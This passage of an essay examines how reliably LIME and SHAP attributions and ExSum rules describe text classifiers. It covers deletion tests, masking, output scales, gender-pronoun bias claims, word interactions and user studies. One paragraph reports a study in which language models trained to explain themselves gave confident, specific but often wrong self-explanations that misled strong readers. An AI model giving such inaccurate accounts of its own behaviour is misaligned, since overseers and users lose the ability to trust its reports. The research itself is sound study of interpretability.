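Recent tests on words are more favourable to LIME and SHAP. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares five sets of word values for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 100 inputs. Deleting the words ranked highest by LIME or either of two SHAP variants changed the prediction more than deleting words chosen at random or words ranked by removing one at a time. So the values contain information about the model. Of the three, LIME did best when the test measured the drop after deleting the top words, and a SHAP variant called S1-SHAP did best when the test tracked the prediction through successive deletions.

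The ranking can change even more between tasks. *DeepFaith* (2025) scores explainers on ten measures of faithfulness, and the mean rank of feature ablation (removing a feature and recording the change) varies from 3.5 on one task to 8.5 on another. An explainer's good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful to another.

Deletion tests have a further weakness because LIME and SHAP also compute their values by removing words. A model may respond to a sentence with missing words in ways that have little to do with how it processes a complete one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern by defining attribution values as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input within some tolerance and training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Unless the film-review classifier was trained on reviews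 with missing words, its SHAP values would fail the second requirement, however well they predicted the effect of deletions.

The evidence is weaker still for the internal signals of a language model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, most associations between SHAP values and measured effects disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons. Results from a sample of 20 signals also depended on which 20 were chosen.

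### Rules that would survive another explainer

Nobody has published scores for the film-review or question-pair rules under a second explainer. A small example from Herbinger and colleagues suggests which kinds of rule are fragile. Their model is

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where *x*<sub>1</sub> averages zero, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are each -1 or 1 with equal probability, and *x*<sub>4</sub> tends to be higher when *x*<sub>3</sub> is 1. An explainer that measures each feature on its own gives *x*<sub>1</sub> a value of zero, because its effect cancels out over the two values of *x*<sub>2</sub>. An explainer that measures it with all the other features known gives 3*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. SHAP splits the interaction equally and gives 1.5*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. A rule that *x*<sub>1</sub> has a value of zero would have a validity of 100% with the first explainer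 and about 0% with the others.

Rules about *x*<sub>4</sub> depend on the masking method, which determines how the explainer fills in absent features. If the method ignores the link between *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub>, the attribution to *x*<sub>4</sub> is 2*x*<sub>4</sub>. If it accounts for the link, the attribution also includes an amount for what *x*<sub>4</sub> indicates about *x*<sub>3</sub>. At *x*<sub>4</sub> = 1, this raises the value from 2 to about 2.76, so a rule that predicts a narrow range around 2 would fail. A rule that predicts only the sign would still hold, because the added amount always has the same sign as *x*<sub>4</sub>.

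The size of a word's effect also depends on the output scale. Suppose that deleting a word from one review lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.97, and deleting a word from another review lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50. In probability, the second word has five times the effect of the first. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the changes are about 1.1 and 0.4, so the first word has the larger effect. The choice of scale could affect the contrast in the question-pair rules. If the model is more certain when it predicts "different", its attribution values for those predictions will be small on the probability scale partly because of that certainty, and the contrast might shrink or reverse in log-odds.

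By this reasoning, the rule for strongly negative adjectives probably reflects the model's behaviour, because it predicts the sign of a strong effect and a modest minimum size. The rule that gives stop words a slightly positive range is more doubtful. Its authors attribute that range to the ungrammatical sentences created by masking words, and an explainer that replaced words instead would create fewer such sentences. A rule that predicts exact zeros may reflect only LIME's cap on the number of words in an explanation.

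Comparing explainers side by side reveals such problems. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) display rules extracted from a random forest next to values from LIME and two versions of SHAP. On credit and weather data, they found discrepancies between the rules and the attribution values that they would have missed with a single method. Users judge the agreement by eye, and only three specialists evaluated the tool. ExSum's scores could quantify the agreement. A rule's author would keep its condition, refit its range for each explainer on the construction set, and compare the gains over chance on the evaluation set. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution values. Anyone publishing a rule would need to report at least its explainer, masking method and output scale.

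### The claim about gendered pronouns

According to Zewe, if the rules that male pronouns contribute positively and female pronouns negatively both have high validity, "the model is likely biased."

High validity alone does not show that a model is biased. A rule that predicts positive values counts 0.0001 as a success, even though a value that small has no practical effect. In the film reviews, about 60% of all words have a value of at least 0.01, so a rule that male pronouns contribute positively could be right more than half the time even if the model had no gender bias. A test for bias needs to compare male and female pronouns with each other as well as with zero.

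Both rules can even be highly valid for a model that treats the pronouns identically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any pronoun makes the model slightly more certain, raising the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.95 in a sentence of praise and lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 in a sentence of criticism. An explainer that deletes the pronoun to measure its effect gives it a score of 0.05 in the first case and -0.05 in the second. Now suppose that 90% of the sentences with male pronouns are praise and 90% of those with female pronouns are criticism. Each rule then has a validity of 90% because of this imbalance in the reviews, even though exchanging "he" and "she" would not change any prediction.

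Low validity would not show that a model is free of gender bias either. A classifier could ignore pronouns but still respond to first names or to the word "actress". Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah note that job title may correlate with gender in a loan model, but they leave such features out of their discussion for simplicity.

A more direct test is to swap the gendered words in each review, run the model again and compare the predictions. This measures the effect of "she" instead of "he", which is what the question is about, while SHAP compares "she" with a missing word. The pronoun rules still help in deciding where to look, especially when nobody knows in advance which words to swap.

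### Interactions and rewritten reviews

One number per word also leaves out how words work together. Earlier, the two-word review "not good" had SHAP values of 0.05 for "good" and -0.45 for "not". A very different model produces the same two values:

| Words known | Original model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

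In the other model, "good" always adds 0.05 and "not" always subtracts 0.45, so the words do not interact. No rule about this review could distinguish the two models. Testing a rule on many reviews helps only if some of them contain "good" without "not", where "good" would add 0.40 in one model and 0.05 in the other.

Redundant words cause a different problem. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and either is enough for a firmly negative prediction, deleting only one does not change the prediction. An explainer that deletes one word at a time therefore gives both words a score of zero, while SHAP divides the effect equally between them.

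Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah tested a rule on rewritten reviews without using word-level values. The rule, that negating a review moves the prediction to the other side of 0.5, held for only 30.4% of the rewrites, about 20 percentage points below chance. For reviews of at most six words, it held about six percentage points above chance.

Polyjuice, the rewriting program, produced many negations that were not real ones, such as "No tails!" for "Tailored to entertain!", and the score cannot separate Polyjuice's errors from the classifier's. A validity of about 30% could mean that 30% of the rewrites were real negations and the classifier responded to all of them, or that 60% were real and it responded to half. To separate the two, a person would have to check the rewrites and score only the real negations. Rules about rewritten inputs therefore depend on the program that rewrites them, much as attribution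 rules depend on the explainer.

### Whether the scores measure human understanding

*ExSum* presents its scores as measures of how well people understand a model, but it includes no user study. The scores apply to written rules, whether or not anyone can remember or use them. The list of over 500 single-word rules for film reviews scored slightly better against chance than the nine hand-written rules. The objection that nobody could make sense of that list rests on judgement, since none of the three scores measures whether people can understand the rules.

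A common test of understanding is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, which means predicting the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, which means predicting how the output changes when the input changes.

Recent results are discouraging, although they concern explanations that language models write about themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models read explanations from two others, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. The explanations did not help the readers predict how the two models would behave on changed inputs. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims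 that were often wrong.

The figures on people using attribution values come from older work. In Ribeiro's 2018 study, LIME explanations did not reliably help people. On the reoffending data, people were less accurate after seeing two explanations than before seeing any, although the groups were so small that this could be chance. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah describe results from several other studies as mostly negative and suspect that people misunderstood the explanations.

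ExSum rules might reduce such misunderstandings, but that is a hypothesis. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks people to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations, and a similar design could test the hypothesis. One group would see the nine film-review rules and another a few SHAP explanations. Both groups would predict attribution values for new reviews, and then the classifier's output after a change to the text. The rules could well improve predictions of attribution values but not of the classifier's output, since they describe attribution values and do not combine to give a predicted class.

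### Validity on new data

Even with a faithful explainer, a rule's validity is an average over one collection of inputs, so it changes with the mix of cases. Suppose a rule for positive words is right 45% of the time when the word follows a negation and 95% of the time otherwise. If 10% of the positive words follow a negation, the rule's validity is 90%. On a website where 40% do, it falls to 75%, although the model has not changed. Reporting validity separately for each group would let readers estimate it for a different mix.

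Scaling can break a rule too, because the common factor depends on the largest absolute value in the test set. If a new collection contains a value 25% larger than the old maximum and someone recalculates the factor, all other scaled values shrink to 80% of their former size. An adjective's value of -0.07 then becomes -0.056, which is outside the range for strongly negative adjectives (-1 to -0.06). Keeping the old factor prevents this, but some new values may then exceed 1 in absolute value, so the outer limits of the ranges have to be dropped.

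Checking a rule on new reviews is fairly easy because it requires attribution values but no true labels, unless the rule's condition refers to them. The sentiment scores are harder to replace because they came with the film-review dataset. Anyone testing the rules on other texts would need a new source of scores, and differences between the two sets would change which words each rule covers.
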